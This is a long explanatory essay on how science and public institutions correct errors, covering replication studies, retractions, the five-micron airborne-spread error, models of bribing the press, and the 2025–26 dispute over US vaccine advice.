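In *Can the Behavioral Sciences Self-Correct?*, Romero (2016) used simulations to test whether scientists can correct errors by replicating an experiment many times and combining the results in a meta-analysis, a weighted average of all the studies on a question. This method found the true effect under ideal conditions, but it could fail when researchers lacked the resources for large samples, favoured a particular result, or published only positive findings.

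Suppose tutoring raises pupils' test scores by 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect. Each study compares 50 tutored pupils with 50 others, so its estimate is typically off by about 0.2. Journals accept only studies that show a statistically significant benefit, which here means an estimate above 0.39. The table compares this case with one in which tutoring has no effect.

| | Tutoring raises scores by 0.2 | Tutoring does nothing |
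|---|---|---|
| Share of studies that journals publish | 17% | 2.5% |
| Average published estimate | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Share of published estimates above 0.51 | 34% | 20% |

A reader who averages the published studies will think tutoring has a large effect in either world. More replications only make the reader more confident in the wrong number. If journals published everything, 100 studies would put the effect within about 0.04 of the truth. Larger samples would also help, because with 1,000 pupils in each group, 99 percent of studies of the real effect would pass the filter, and their average would be almost exactly right.

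Bruner and Holman (2019), in *Self-correction in science*, replied that better ways of combining studies can correct for publication bias, and compared several of them. The last row of the table shows how. If 34 of 100 published estimates are above 0.51, the effect is probably real, whereas about 20 would suggest that journals had just selected lucky results. An analyst who knows how journals filter results can work backwards to the true effect. They add that this requires a commitment to finding the truth as well as new techniques.

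Publication bias is hard to correct because analysts seldom know how results were filtered for publication. Researchers may also try several analyses until one gives a significant result (p-hacking), which changes the pattern that the correction relies on. Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn (2018) doubt most statistical cures for publication bias and prefer that researchers disclose what they did and preregister their plans by recording them publicly in advance. On their blog, Data Colada, they warn that trim-and-fill, a popular correction, corrects far too little when the bias is worst. Romero and Sprenger (2021) found that switching to Bayesian statistics would remove important causes of exaggeration but would not be enough by itself.

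Recent results partly support Bruner and Holman. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that some bias-correcting methods came close to the true effect when they combined an original study with a replication. But the replications came from a project that reported its results whatever they were, and without such studies the methods would have had much less evidence to use.

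### How much checking is enough?

Scientists build on each other's findings, so one error can spoil many later papers. *Is This Correct?* (Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues, 2022) models a literature in which each new paper builds on one earlier paper, usually a popular one. With probability p, a new paper's author checks the chain of papers behind it, going back k links. If the author finds an error, everyone learns that the papers between the error and the new paper are unsound, and nobody builds on them again.

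Ben-Eliezer and colleagues first asked what happens to the descendants of a single error:

- The error always dies out if authors check at least six papers in seven and go back at least five links.
- It can survive forever if they check a quarter or fewer, however far back they go.
- It can also survive forever if they go back only two links, even if they check nearly every paper.

Shallow checks fail because new papers keep building on later papers in the chain, and their authors don't look back far enough to find the source of the error. Checking fewer than six in seven papers may be enough, since nobody has settled what happens at rates between one in four and six in seven. Deep checks also limit the damage even when authors rarely make them. If authors check one paper in four but go back at least 26 links, the error may survive, but the connected groups of undetected papers that descend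 from it stay a negligible share of the literature.

*Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes* (Brandenberger, Marcussen and colleagues, 2023) extended the model to papers that build on several others and to saboteurs who add falsehoods on purpose. Errors still disappear if checks are frequent and deep enough and saboteurs are rare. When every paper builds on at least three others, checking two links back can be enough, because there are more routes to the mistake. But errors can persist forever if authors check less often than they introduce new mistakes.

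Correction also takes time to reach people. *Information Spread with Error Correction* (Ben-Eliezer, Mossel and Sudan, 2021) models a claim that people sometimes garble as they pass it on. Each person hears it from one other person and, in every round, has some chance of checking with that person again. Suppose the chance is one-half and each person tells two others. After 20 rounds, about two million people have heard the claim, but the reliably correct version has travelled only about ten steps and reached about 2,000 of them. The rest have whichever version last reached them. In a network that grows this fast, what most people believe is soon almost unrelated to the truth, although everyone eventually gets the right version if the spreading stops.

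Both models optimistically assume that people believe a correction once they receive it. The model of the literature also assumes everyone hears about an error as soon as one author finds it.

### What SCORE found

The US defence research agency DARPA funded the SCORE programme (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence) to test the reliability of published social science. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers. They found that 49 percent of the papers replicated by the usual standard, which is a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. About 10 percent produced a significant result in the opposite direction.

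The median effect also shrank, from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in an outcome, and 0.10 for 1 percent. Tyner and colleagues expected some decline because they had chosen only positive results, which are more likely than others to be inflated by chance. In a separate sample of 200 papers, they estimated that 90 percent of the reported results were statistically significant, which suggests that journals still publish few nonsignificant results.

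The replication success rate depends heavily on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues used 13 definitions and got rates from 29 to 75 percent. The highest rate came from pooling each replication with the original study, which counted the original result, possibly exaggerated, as evidence for itself. The lowest came from a test that required the original effect to fall within the replication's margin of error. A replication can fail that test by finding a larger effect than the original did.

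A failed replication doesn't show that a claim is false. The median replication used a sample of 545, which would almost never miss a correlation of 0.25 but would miss one of 0.10 about a third of the time. López-Nicolás concluded that one original study and one replication often aren't enough to tell whether the replication succeeded. Combining the two studies and correcting for bias still left some effect in 59 to 81 percent of the pairs, usually much closer in size to the replication's result than to the original's. Many of the claimed effects are therefore probably real but smaller than the papers reported.

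Other SCORE teams reanalysed the original data instead of collecting more. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, found that data were available for only 24 percent of 600 papers. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), they repeated the analyses in 143 papers and got exactly the published result for 54 percent and at least roughly the same result for 74 percent. When the authors had shared both data and code, those figures were 77 and 91 percent.

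In a third study, at least five analysts separately reanalyzed the data from each of 100 papers, using whatever method they thought best. They reached the original conclusion 74 percent of the time, no clear conclusion 24 percent of the time, and the opposite conclusion 2 percent of the time. But only 34 percent of their analyses gave almost the same effect size as the original. Readers of a single paper see only one analysis, so they can't tell how much the result depended on the choice of method.

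People predicted fairly well which claims would replicate. They were right 76 percent of the time with one way of collecting forecasts and 78 percent with another. Specialists may therefore already doubt many weak findings that outsiders accept. SCORE's three automated methods were unreliable. Tyner's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2026) reports that in the final round of a later contest, only 8 of 15 teams' programs did better than giving every claim a 50 percent chance.

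SCORE's papers date from 2009 to 2018, and many journals have since tightened their rules on sharing data. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports checks on 64 articles that one leading journal published in 2024 and 2025. The final dataset was fully available for about three-quarters of them, a far higher share than in SCORE's sample, though one journal can't be fairly compared with SCORE's 62. Teams fully reproduced 58 percent of the articles when they started from that dataset, but only 28 percent when they started from the raw data, because they often couldn't reconstruct how the authors had cleaned the data and decided whom to exclude.

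### What happens after someone finds an error

A journal can retract a paper, formally withdrawing its findings. In a 2013 study of about 2,000 retracted biomedical papers, Grant Steen, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang found that retraction took an average of 33 months, or nearly four years in cases of fraud. The Lancet took 12 years to retract Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, but it retracted a 2020 paper on treating Covid-19 with hydroxychloroquine in 13 days, after its authors couldn't produce the data for an audit.

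Scientists may abandon a claim long before a journal retracts it. In 2010 Science published a paper reporting that a bacterium could use arsenic in its DNA. Two other teams contradicted the claim in 2012, and few biologists believed it after that. Science retracted the paper only in July 2025, over the authors' objections.

Many researchers never notice a retraction. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined about 13,000 passages that cited biomedical papers after their retraction, and only about 5 percent mentioned the retraction.

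Failed replications get even less attention. Paul von Hippel followed the citations of 98 psychology articles that other researchers had tried to replicate in 2015. Articles that failed to replicate lost only 5 to 9 percent of their citations compared with those that replicated, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Fewer than 3 percent of the articles that cited the originals also cited the replication. Citations are a rough measure, since authors sometimes cite a paper to criticise it, but anyone criticising a finding for failing to replicate would normally cite the replication.

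Better search tools might help. FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?* lets anyone look up replications of more than 4,700 findings. FORRT's *Making Replications Count* describes a browser extension that shows these results beside a paper. It also describes a planned randomised trial to test whether it helps to notify authors who have just posted a draft.

A paper's authors are usually best placed to correct it, because they know what they tried and left out. In *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) surveyed 316 researchers, of whom 44 percent had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings. These researchers had made their loss of confidence public in only 17 percent of those cases. The most common reason for it, at 52 percent, was that they had used questionable practices such as p-hacking.

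Among researchers who kept quiet about their doubts, 68 percent weren't sure enough that they were wrong, and 46 percent thought the finding too obscure to matter. A third worried about hurting their coauthors' feelings, and a quarter about how others would see the admission. The respondents were volunteers, mostly recruited through online groups, so the true rates may differ. But researchers clearly have an incentive to leave old papers uncorrected, because corrections take time they could spend on new ones.

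Open data can make correction much quicker. Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine had reported that women preferred more attractive make-up when their testosterone was high. A colleague who wanted to use their data for a workshop noticed a problem with the statistical model. Jones and DeBruine looked into it for a couple of days, found that the effect was no longer significant, and asked the journal to retract the paper.

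### The five-micron rule

An error made about sixty years earlier influenced health agencies' early advice on Covid-19. On March 28, 2020, the WHO wrote on Twitter, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." Its guidance, like many textbooks, divided exhaled particles into two groups at a width of five microns (five thousandths of a millimetre). Larger ones supposedly fell to the ground within a metre or two, and only smaller ones floated. Officials who thought the virus travelled mainly in the larger particles therefore stressed distance and handwashing more than ventilation.

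The five-micron rule conflicts with physics. A ten-micron drop takes about eight minutes to fall 1.5 metres in still air, and air currents can carry it across a room in that time. A drop ten times as wide falls about 100 times as fast, so a 100-micron drop falls the same distance in several seconds. A sensible boundary would therefore be closer to 100 microns than to five.

Linsey Marr, an engineer at Virginia Tech who studies airborne particles, had looked for the evidence behind the rule and found none. Katherine Randall, a graduate student, then traced its history with Marr, the historian Thomas Ewing and others. In the 1930s the engineer William Wells had put the boundary near 100 microns. Later experiments showed that tuberculosis infects people through particles under about five microns, because larger ones don't get deep enough into the lungs. Health officials in the 1960s apparently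 mistook the size that reaches the deep lung for the size that floats. Textbooks then repeated the five-micron figure.

Anyone who had checked the rule by going back one or two citations would probably have found another textbook or guideline. In Ben-Eliezer and colleagues' model of the literature, such shallow checks let errors survive.

In July 2020, 239 scientists backed an open letter asking health agencies to take airborne spread seriously. The WHO soon conceded that it was possible, and by May 2021 both it and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention acknowledged that people catch the virus by inhaling airborne particles. In 2024 the WHO adopted new terms that dropped the five-micron boundary. Randall and her colleagues published their history only in 2021, so outbreaks probably did more to change the advice. At one choir practice in Washington State, for example, a single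 singer apparently infected most of the others. But the history explained why so many experts had been confident, and the people who found it came from outside infection control.

### Reforms that researchers have measured

Registering a clinical trial means publicly naming its main outcome before the results are in. Otherwise, researchers can measure many outcomes and feature whichever looks best. If a useless drug has a 2.5 percent chance of seeming to help on any one outcome, it has a 22 percent chance of seeming to help on at least one of ten unrelated outcomes.

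Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared 55 large trials of heart treatments that a US government institute had funded. Of the 30 published before 2000, about when registration became standard, 57 percent reported a benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 8 percent did. Roughly half of the later trials did find a benefit on some other outcome, which researchers might once have presented as the main one. But registration was not the only change between the two periods. Ordinary heart care also improved, for example, which left less room for new drugs to help.

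Registration also works poorly if nobody enforces it. Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their registered plans and found that 58 had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. They wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters, typically after about three months. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Goldacre found that only 41 percent of trials covered by a US reporting law had posted their results within the required year.

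Registered reports deal with publication bias more directly. A journal reviews the question and the methods before the researchers collect data, and promises to publish the results whatever they are. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44 percent of the registered reports and 96 percent of the ordinary articles. In the tutoring example, readers would see all the studies instead of only the ones that passed the filter.

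Part of the gap may exist because researchers choose registered reports for ideas they already doubt. Many of the reports were replications, for instance, but even among the 30 that tested new ideas, only half of the first hypotheses held up. Researchers who stick rigidly to their plans may also miss some unexpected discoveries, although the format lets them report unplanned analyses if they label them.

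Preregistration seems to achieve less when no journal has promised to publish the study. Abel Brodeur and colleagues examined nearly 16,000 test results from economics experiments and found that registration alone did not reduce p-hacking, but a detailed analysis plan did. This fits what Goldacre found in medicine, since a vague plan is easy to depart from and hard for others to check.

Reformers also make mistakes. In 2023 a team of prominent advocates of open science reported in Nature Human Behaviour that new findings replicated very well when laboratories preregistered, used large samples and shared their methods. Critics, including Joseph Bak-Coleman, pointed out that the team had not preregistered the analysis behind its main claim, although the paper said it had. The journal retracted the paper ten months after publication. The retraction removed one of the most direct tests of whether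 these practices work, though it doesn't show that they fail.

None of these reforms finds errors in papers that are already in print. The ERROR project, which began at the University of Bern in 2024, pays people to look for them, much as software companies pay people to find bugs. A reviewer earns up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking an influential paper and a bonus of up to 2,500 francs for finding serious errors. The project needs the authors' consent and cooperation, so it is least likely to check the work of those who have something to hide. It planned to check 100 papers in four years, far too few to show whether the prospect of being checked makes authors more careful. Software can check many more papers. *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research* (Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro, 2026) flagged discrepancies in 3,460 economics articles, though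 somebody still has to work out which discrepancies matter.

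## Do rival institutions protect the truth or split the public?

Replication and open data help only if critics are free to publish what they find. A government that has captured the official source may try to silence the critics too, but that is harder when there are many newspapers or a second medical body. Rivals also let people choose whichever source matches what they already believe. Economists have modelled both effects, and both have appeared since 2025 in a dispute over American vaccine advice.

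### The cost of silencing every newsroom

Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, modelled a politician who pays the press to hide wrongdoing. Several news outlets have the same proof, and the politician secretly offers each one money to keep quiet. Outlets that publish share the audience equally. If any outlet publishes, every voter finds out and the politician loses office.

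Suppose a politician wants to buy the silence of 12 outlets about a story that would bring in $4 million in sales and advertising. An outlet that expects the other 11 to stay quiet could publish alone and earn the whole $4 million. The politician therefore has to offer every outlet $4 million, rather than the $333,000 or so that each would earn if all 12 published.

Bribes also cost the politician more than the outlets receive, because the politician has to hide them or disguise them, perhaps as a law that helps the owner's other businesses. Let τ be the politician's cost of giving an outlet one dollar's worth of benefit, a the value of the story to an outlet that publishes alone, r the value of staying in office, and n the number of outlets. Buying silence is worthwhile only if

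n × τ × a < r, or n < r / (τ × a)

If τ is 2 and r is $100 million, the limit is 100 / (2 × 4), or 12.5 outlets. Twelve outlets cost $96 million, so the politician pays. A thirteenth would raise the cost to $104 million, and the story would come out.

To see what voters gain from a free press, suppose that 60 percent of politicians are honest and that reporters find proof against half of the rest. If the press is captured, nobody loses office, and the chance of an honest politician in the next term stays at 60 percent. If the press is free, 20 percent of politicians lose office and 60 percent of their successors are honest, which raises the chance to 72 percent.

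The number of outlets depends on what it costs to open one. In the example, an average of $2 million in revenue is available, because reporters find proof only half the time. If an outlet costs $125,000 to set up, the market can support 16, too many for the politician to bribe. If licence fees double the cost, the market can support only eight, and the politician can afford to bribe them all. Four more outlets would then open just to collect bribes, bringing the total to 12, none of them independent.

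Besley and Prat also let outlets choose how much to spend on investigation. The politician then has to pay only the outlets that have found the proof, so a hundred websites that merely comment on other people's reporting add no protection.

Besley and Prat compared this with data from 88 countries. Where the state owned a large share of the newspaper market, the head of government had been in office for an average of 12.4 years, compared with 5.2 years elsewhere. Countries with concentrated newspaper ownership showed a similar pattern. Besley and Prat call this evidence crude, and leaders who stay in power longer also have more opportunity to take over newspapers.

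### What Montesinos paid

Better evidence comes from Peru, where Vladimiro Montesinos, the secret police chief, largely ran the country for President Alberto Fujimori in the 1990s. He bribed politicians, judges and the media, demanded receipts and filmed many of the meetings. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used these records to compare what he paid each group.

| Recipients | Approximate total per month |
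|---|---|
| Television channels | More than $3 million |
| Politicians, to secure a majority in Congress | Under $300,000 |
| Judges | $250,000, a guess from incomplete records |

Fujimori's party was ten votes short of a majority in Congress, so Montesinos could choose which of the 69 opposition members to bribe, and he bribed 17. He had to bribe all five private television broadcasters, because one honest channel could expose him to the whole country. The largest received $1.5 million a month. Television owners may have received more than judges partly because they were richer, although many were deeply in debt and needed the money.

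Montesinos did not bribe Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of viewers. In September 2000 an opposition congressman obtained a tape of Montesinos bribing a politician, and Channel N showed it repeatedly. The other channels then broadcast it too, despite Montesinos's threats, and the government collapsed.

The case also shows that the model leaves out the government's power to punish owners. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of another channel, said he had refused a $19 million bribe. The government stripped him of his Peruvian citizenship, which made it illegal for him to own a television station, and a friendly judge gave control to other shareholders. This led to protests at home and a censure from the US House of Representatives. But a government that can punish owners with few consequences doesn't have to pay them what the model predicts.

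No single honest outlet informed everyone. Newspapers such as La República had criticised the government for years, but Montesinos hardly cared because they had few readers. Channel N then aired a recording that the bigger channels couldn't ignore.

### When each audience gets the news it wants

Even when nobody pays them to stay silent, competing news outlets may mislead readers in order to please them. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, modelled readers who enjoy news that fits their beliefs but dislike obvious distortion. Newspapers in the model slant stories by leaving out facts rather than inventing them. If unemployment rises from 6.1 to 6.3 percent, one paper can report that 200,000 more people are out of work and quote a gloomy economist, while another reports that the rate "inched up" and quotes a cheerful one.

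Suppose the economy grew 0.4 percent, and readers' beliefs range evenly from a 1 percent fall to 1 percent growth. Suppose readers also care as much about having their beliefs confirmed as about avoiding distortion. A newspaper then leaves an impression halfway between the data and the belief it caters to.

- A single newspaper caters to the average reader, who believes that growth was zero. It leaves the impression that the economy grew by 0.2 percent.
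- Two competing newspapers move apart, because similar papers have to compete on price. In equilibrium one caters to a belief in a 1.5 percent fall and the other to a belief in 1.5 percent growth, both more extreme than any reader's. One leaves the impression that the economy shrank by 0.55 percent, and the other that it grew by 0.95 percent.

Competition has made the average reader worse informed. A reader who buys both papers can do better by combining their facts, since each paper prints what the other omits. Averaging the two papers just gives 0.2 percent again. Few people follow rival outlets for long, and the Fox News viewers who were paid to watch CNN went back to Fox.

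If all readers hold the same belief, competition lowers the price of newspapers but doesn't give even a careful reader a more accurate picture, because both newspapers slant the story the same way. Mullainathan and Shleifer suggest that this may happen with news about a foreign country that everyone dislikes. If readers want only accuracy, neither a single newspaper nor two competing ones will slant the news.

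A divided audience also makes Besley and Prat's politician harder to expose. Suppose there are 16 outlets, but the politician can win with the votes of people who trust only six of them. Silencing those six costs at most $48 million, well below the $100 million that office is worth. The other ten can publish the proof without changing the result. Rivals therefore protect the public best when both sides trust at least one outlet in common.

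### A new vaccine committee

American vaccine policy is a recent test of how much rival institutions can do when the government takes over an expert body. Since 1964 the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. Its members are outside experts who review the evidence and vote in public. Their recommendations affect what insurers pay for, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). Since 1993 the committee has also decided which vaccines the federal Vaccines for Children programme provides free to about half of American children.

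In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members of the vaccine advisory committee and chose replacements. He wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the committee had persistent conflicts of interest and had become a rubber stamp for new vaccines, and that replacing everyone would restore public trust. His opponents have since accused him of capturing the committee, as he had accused the drug industry of doing.

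The available figures give limited support to Kennedy's reasons. He cited a 2009 inspector general's report that found omissions in 97 percent of the disclosure forms it examined, but those forms came from all of the CDC's advisory committees, and an incomplete form is not a conflict of interest. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues reported in JAMA in August 2025 that the share of ACIP members declaring a conflict fell from 43 percent in 2000 to 5 percent in 2024. Most of the recent conflicts involved research funding rather than personal income. These figures could miss ties that members did not disclose, but they show that the problem Kennedy described was much worse 25 years earlier.

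The public as a whole had not lost trust in the CDC either. *One Year In* (2026), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, reports that 77 percent of adults said they had trusted the agency's health recommendations in spring 2025, and that the share had stayed close to 75 percent since 2022. Kennedy's case for lost trust was stronger among Republicans, of whom 63 percent trusted the recommendations.

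The new committee soon began to change the advice. In September 2025 it recommended against giving children under four a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and postponed a vote on hepatitis B (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What to Know*). In December it voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B shot at birth for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus. It also weakened its advice on Covid-19 vaccines.

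The largest change came on January 5, 2026, without a committee vote. The CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommended for all children from 17 to 11, according to CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment*. It now advised some vaccines, including flu and rotavirus, only for children at high risk or after a talk with a doctor. Officials pointed out that other rich countries, especially Denmark, recommend fewer vaccines. But Denmark has universal health care and tests nearly every pregnant woman for hepatitis B, so leaving a vaccine off its list carries less risk.

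### The rival schedules

Other organisations began to publish their own advice. The American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors, broke with the government over Covid-19 vaccines in August 2025. In January 2026 it issued a full childhood schedule that kept the vaccines the CDC had just demoted.

The Vaccine Integrity Project, at the University of Minnesota, took over part of the committee's evidence review. Rochelle Walensky, a former CDC director, told a medical conference covered by IDSA Reporter that the project publishes its search methods so that others can see how it reached its conclusions. Medical societies can use its reviews when writing their recommendations.

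Groups of states did something similar. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed one alliance in September 2025, and several northeastern states formed another. By early 2026, about half the states had said they would not follow the new federal schedule for at least some vaccines. Florida moved in the opposite direction when its surgeon general announced a plan to end all school vaccine requirements.

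The trade group for health insurers promised in September 2025 that its members would keep covering all the vaccines ACIP had recommended at the start of that month, including Covid-19 vaccines, until the end of 2026. The federal changes therefore didn't immediately make vaccines more expensive for most families with private insurance.

A parent who sees the Academy, the Minnesota project and a state alliance agree isn't seeing three independent opinions, because they rely on many of the same trials and some of them use each other's reviews. Kennedy has pointed out that vaccine makers donate to the Academy, which is a fair reason to look at its evidence more closely. The published search methods make that possible, at least for people with the training to repeat the work.

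### In court

The Academy and other medical groups sued, and federal judge Brian Murphy ruled largely in their favour on March 16, 2026. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*, reports that Murphy blocked 13 of Kennedy's appointees from serving, suspended the January cuts and set aside the new committee's votes. Murphy found that Kennedy had ignored a federal law requiring advisory committees to be balanced and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. According to Techdirt's *U.S. District Court Issues Preliminary Injunction Against RFK, HHS* (2026), the plaintiffs also accused the government of breaking the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets out how agencies must make decisions.

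The court could enforce these rules but not decide which vaccines children need, and Murphy didn't reinstate the dismissed experts. The committee was left without enough members to vote and has not met since.

The two sides blame each other for this. The government says it can't rebuild the committee because the court might block any new members too. CIDRAP's *Welcome! Everything is fine…except there is still no ACIP quorum* counters that Murphy's order covers only the people Kennedy had already appointed, so he could choose qualified replacements through the usual process. The article adds that the government waited 88 days before asking the appeals court to hurry, although the start of flu season was predictable. CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota centre, runs the Vaccine Integrity Project, so it isn't neutral. But the dates are a matter of record, and they make the government's claim of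 urgency less convincing.

The government appealed only the part of the ruling that blocked the 13 appointees. At a hearing on October 6, some of the three appeal judges seemed doubtful about that part. Chief Judge David Barron said that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees, and that it was hard to know what harm this was meant to prevent. Murphy's ruling against the January cuts will stand even if the government wins, because the government did not appeal it.

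On August 10, President Trump signed an executive order telling the CDC to follow an assessment that calls for fewer childhood vaccines. *What Trump's Executive Order Could Mean for Childhood Vaccines* (Mosbergen, 2026) reports that the order also calls for splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella shot into separate ones and pressures states to weaken their vaccine requirements. The White House said the changes would bring policy into line with "gold-standard science" (The New York Sun, *Trump Signs Executive Order Overhauling Childhood Vaccine Schedule*). Medical groups and Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and doctor, condemned the order (Roll Call, *Trump order seeks to stagger childhood vaccination administration*, 2026).

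In November 2026 the committee was still not meeting. The health department was accepting nominations for new members until December 31, and the Infectious Diseases Society of America, one of the groups that sued, was encouraging qualified experts to apply. But new members may have less influence than earlier ones, because a new charter in June narrowed the committee's role in recommending vaccines.

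### Where trust went

The Harvard and de Beaumont researchers polled 2,205 adults between March 19 and April 1, 2026, just after Murphy's ruling, and compared the answers with those from a year earlier.

| Share who trust health recommendations from | Spring 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The CDC, all adults | 77% | 50% |
| The CDC, Democrats | 92% | 34% |
| The CDC, independents | 77% | 47% |
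| The CDC, Republicans | 63% | 67% |
| Their state health department | 80% | 66% |
| Their local health department | 82% | 70% |

Between 2025 and 2026, trust in the CDC fell by 58 points among Democrats and rose by four among Republicans, though the Republican rise is small enough to be due to chance. Democrats went from being 29 points more likely than Republicans to trust the CDC to being 33 points less likely. If Kennedy hoped to win back people who distrusted the agency, he won back few of them, and most of the Democrats who had trusted it no longer did.

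Samuel Bagg's view that people trust whoever their group trusts fits this reversal well. But Democrats also had evidence that the CDC had changed, including the replacement of an entire committee and a judge's finding that many of the new members were unqualified. The poll can't separate the two explanations. It measured trust in the CDC's health recommendations in general, so people who lost trust because of vaccines may now also ignore the agency's warnings about contaminated food.

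State and local agencies kept more of the public's trust than the CDC did, but trust in them also fell, so they didn't gain what the CDC lost. If you picked two adults at random in 2025, there was a 67 percent chance that both trusted their local health department and a 59 percent chance that both trusted the CDC. By 2026 those chances had fallen to 49 and 25 percent. Local departments are now the most widely trusted of these sources, but most are too small to review vaccine evidence themselves. They have to pass on somebody else's conclusions, and people may trust them less once they notice where those conclusions come from.

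People's opinions about vaccines changed much less than their trust in the CDC. The share who called childhood vaccines "very safe" fell from 63 to 57 percent, still slightly above the 54 percent of 2019. In the 2026 poll, 77 percent, including majorities in both parties, said parents should have to vaccinate their children before sending them to school. But 42 percent supported a shorter schedule, so people agreed much less about how many vaccines children need than about whether schools should require them.

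One reason may be that people also learn about vaccines from sources other than the CDC. Many parents ask a doctor they have known for years, and older people may remember the diseases. Beliefs with several sources can survive the loss of one, at least for a while. A new vaccine has no such history, so people's opinions of it are likely to depend more on whichever institution they trust.

### Did fewer children get vaccinated?

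Vaccination rates were already falling before Kennedy replaced the committee. The CDC's survey found that 95.2 percent of kindergartners had both doses of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in the 2019–20 school year, and 92.5 percent in 2024–25. The share without both doses rose by about half, to 7.5 percent. Health officials aim for 95 percent coverage because measles spreads so easily. The United States had more than 2,000 confirmed measles cases in 2025, the most in over 30 years.

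These figures can't yet show the dispute's effects. Most American children get their first measles shot soon after their first birthday and start kindergarten at about five, so parents' decisions in 2026 will mostly show up in the kindergarten survey around 2030.

Hepatitis B shots at birth give a faster signal. A JAMA analysis of medical records found that the share of newborns who received one fell from about 84 percent in early 2023 to about 73 percent in August 2025. The committee didn't vote to change its advice until that December, so the vote can't have caused the decline. Parents may have reacted to earlier criticism of the vaccine, or to the same loss of confidence that helped Kennedy into office. A further drop after December would be easier to attribute to the new advice, but researchers would still have to account for the decline already under way.

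### What the rivals could and couldn't replace

The government did not silence its critics in this case. The Academy, the Minnesota project and the states have their own money and legal standing, so a parent or doctor can easily compare the official advice with another reading of the evidence. A Soviet biologist in 1948 had no such option. Demetre Daskalakis, a former CDC official who now runs the medical side of a health centre in New York, advises doctors to check what they read on the CDC's website against other sources.

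But a medical society that publishes a schedule doesn't gain the committee's legal powers. It can't add a vaccine to the free federal programme, so the poorest children depend most on a committee that isn't meeting. Stobbe (2026) reports in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* that the Food and Drug Administration recently approved a new flu vaccine that had tested well in older adults, while CDC recommendations were stalled. Walensky listed other pending decisions, such as whether to recommend an extra early measles shot for babies during the current outbreak.

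Rival institutions are also short of money and staff. Jason Goldman, a recent president of the American College of Physicians, said that medical societies lack the resources to replace a working committee, and called their efforts "a Band-Aid, but a necessary one". Private donors and volunteers can review a few vaccines a year, but reviewing all of them and watching for rare side effects in millions of people requires a government's records and budget.

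The rival institutions also couldn't preserve a single national answer. Most professional bodies still agree, and most of the public still supports school requirements, so agreement on the value of childhood vaccines has weakened but not collapsed. Agreement on whom to ask has weakened much more. A family that moves from California to Florida will hear different advice from its state government, and may choose which advice to follow based on political party. If the Academy had stayed silent, Americans would have had one vaccine schedule, but doctors who thought it was wrong would have had no organised way to tell the public.

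The rival schedules could still help some people judge a future committee. If its advice mostly matches the Academy's, people who trust the Academy will have reason to think the committee is independent. But people who think the Academy works for the vaccine makers will take this agreement as a sign that industry has captured the committee.

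## Can crowds, markets and citizens' panels settle facts without a trusted authority?

A family that trusts the American Academy of Pediatrics and a family that trusts the CDC no longer share an authority on vaccines. Several methods try to settle facts without one by letting ordinary people or rival experts check them together, under rules meant to stop any one side from deciding the answer.

### How Community Notes chooses a note

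On X, formerly Twitter, volunteers can write a short note correcting a misleading post, for example by linking to evidence that a "new" photograph is ten years old. Other volunteers rate the note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A majority vote would let the larger political camp decide, so X looks for notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful. Researchers call this bridging-based ranking.

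Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the programme's original name, set out a model that predicts every rating from four terms:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The program finds the numbers that best reproduce past ratings, so people who rate notes alike get similar viewpoint scores. Its input doesn't include anyone's politics. The last term is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

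Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have −1. The overall average is 0.3, and nobody is unusually lenient or strict. Everyone in the larger camp rates Note A helpful, and everyone in the smaller camp rates it unhelpful. Three-quarters of each camp rate Note B helpful, and the rest rate it unhelpful.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating in the larger camp | 1 | 0.75 |
| Average rating in the smaller camp | 0 | 0.75 |
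| Average rating overall | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.2 | 0.45 |

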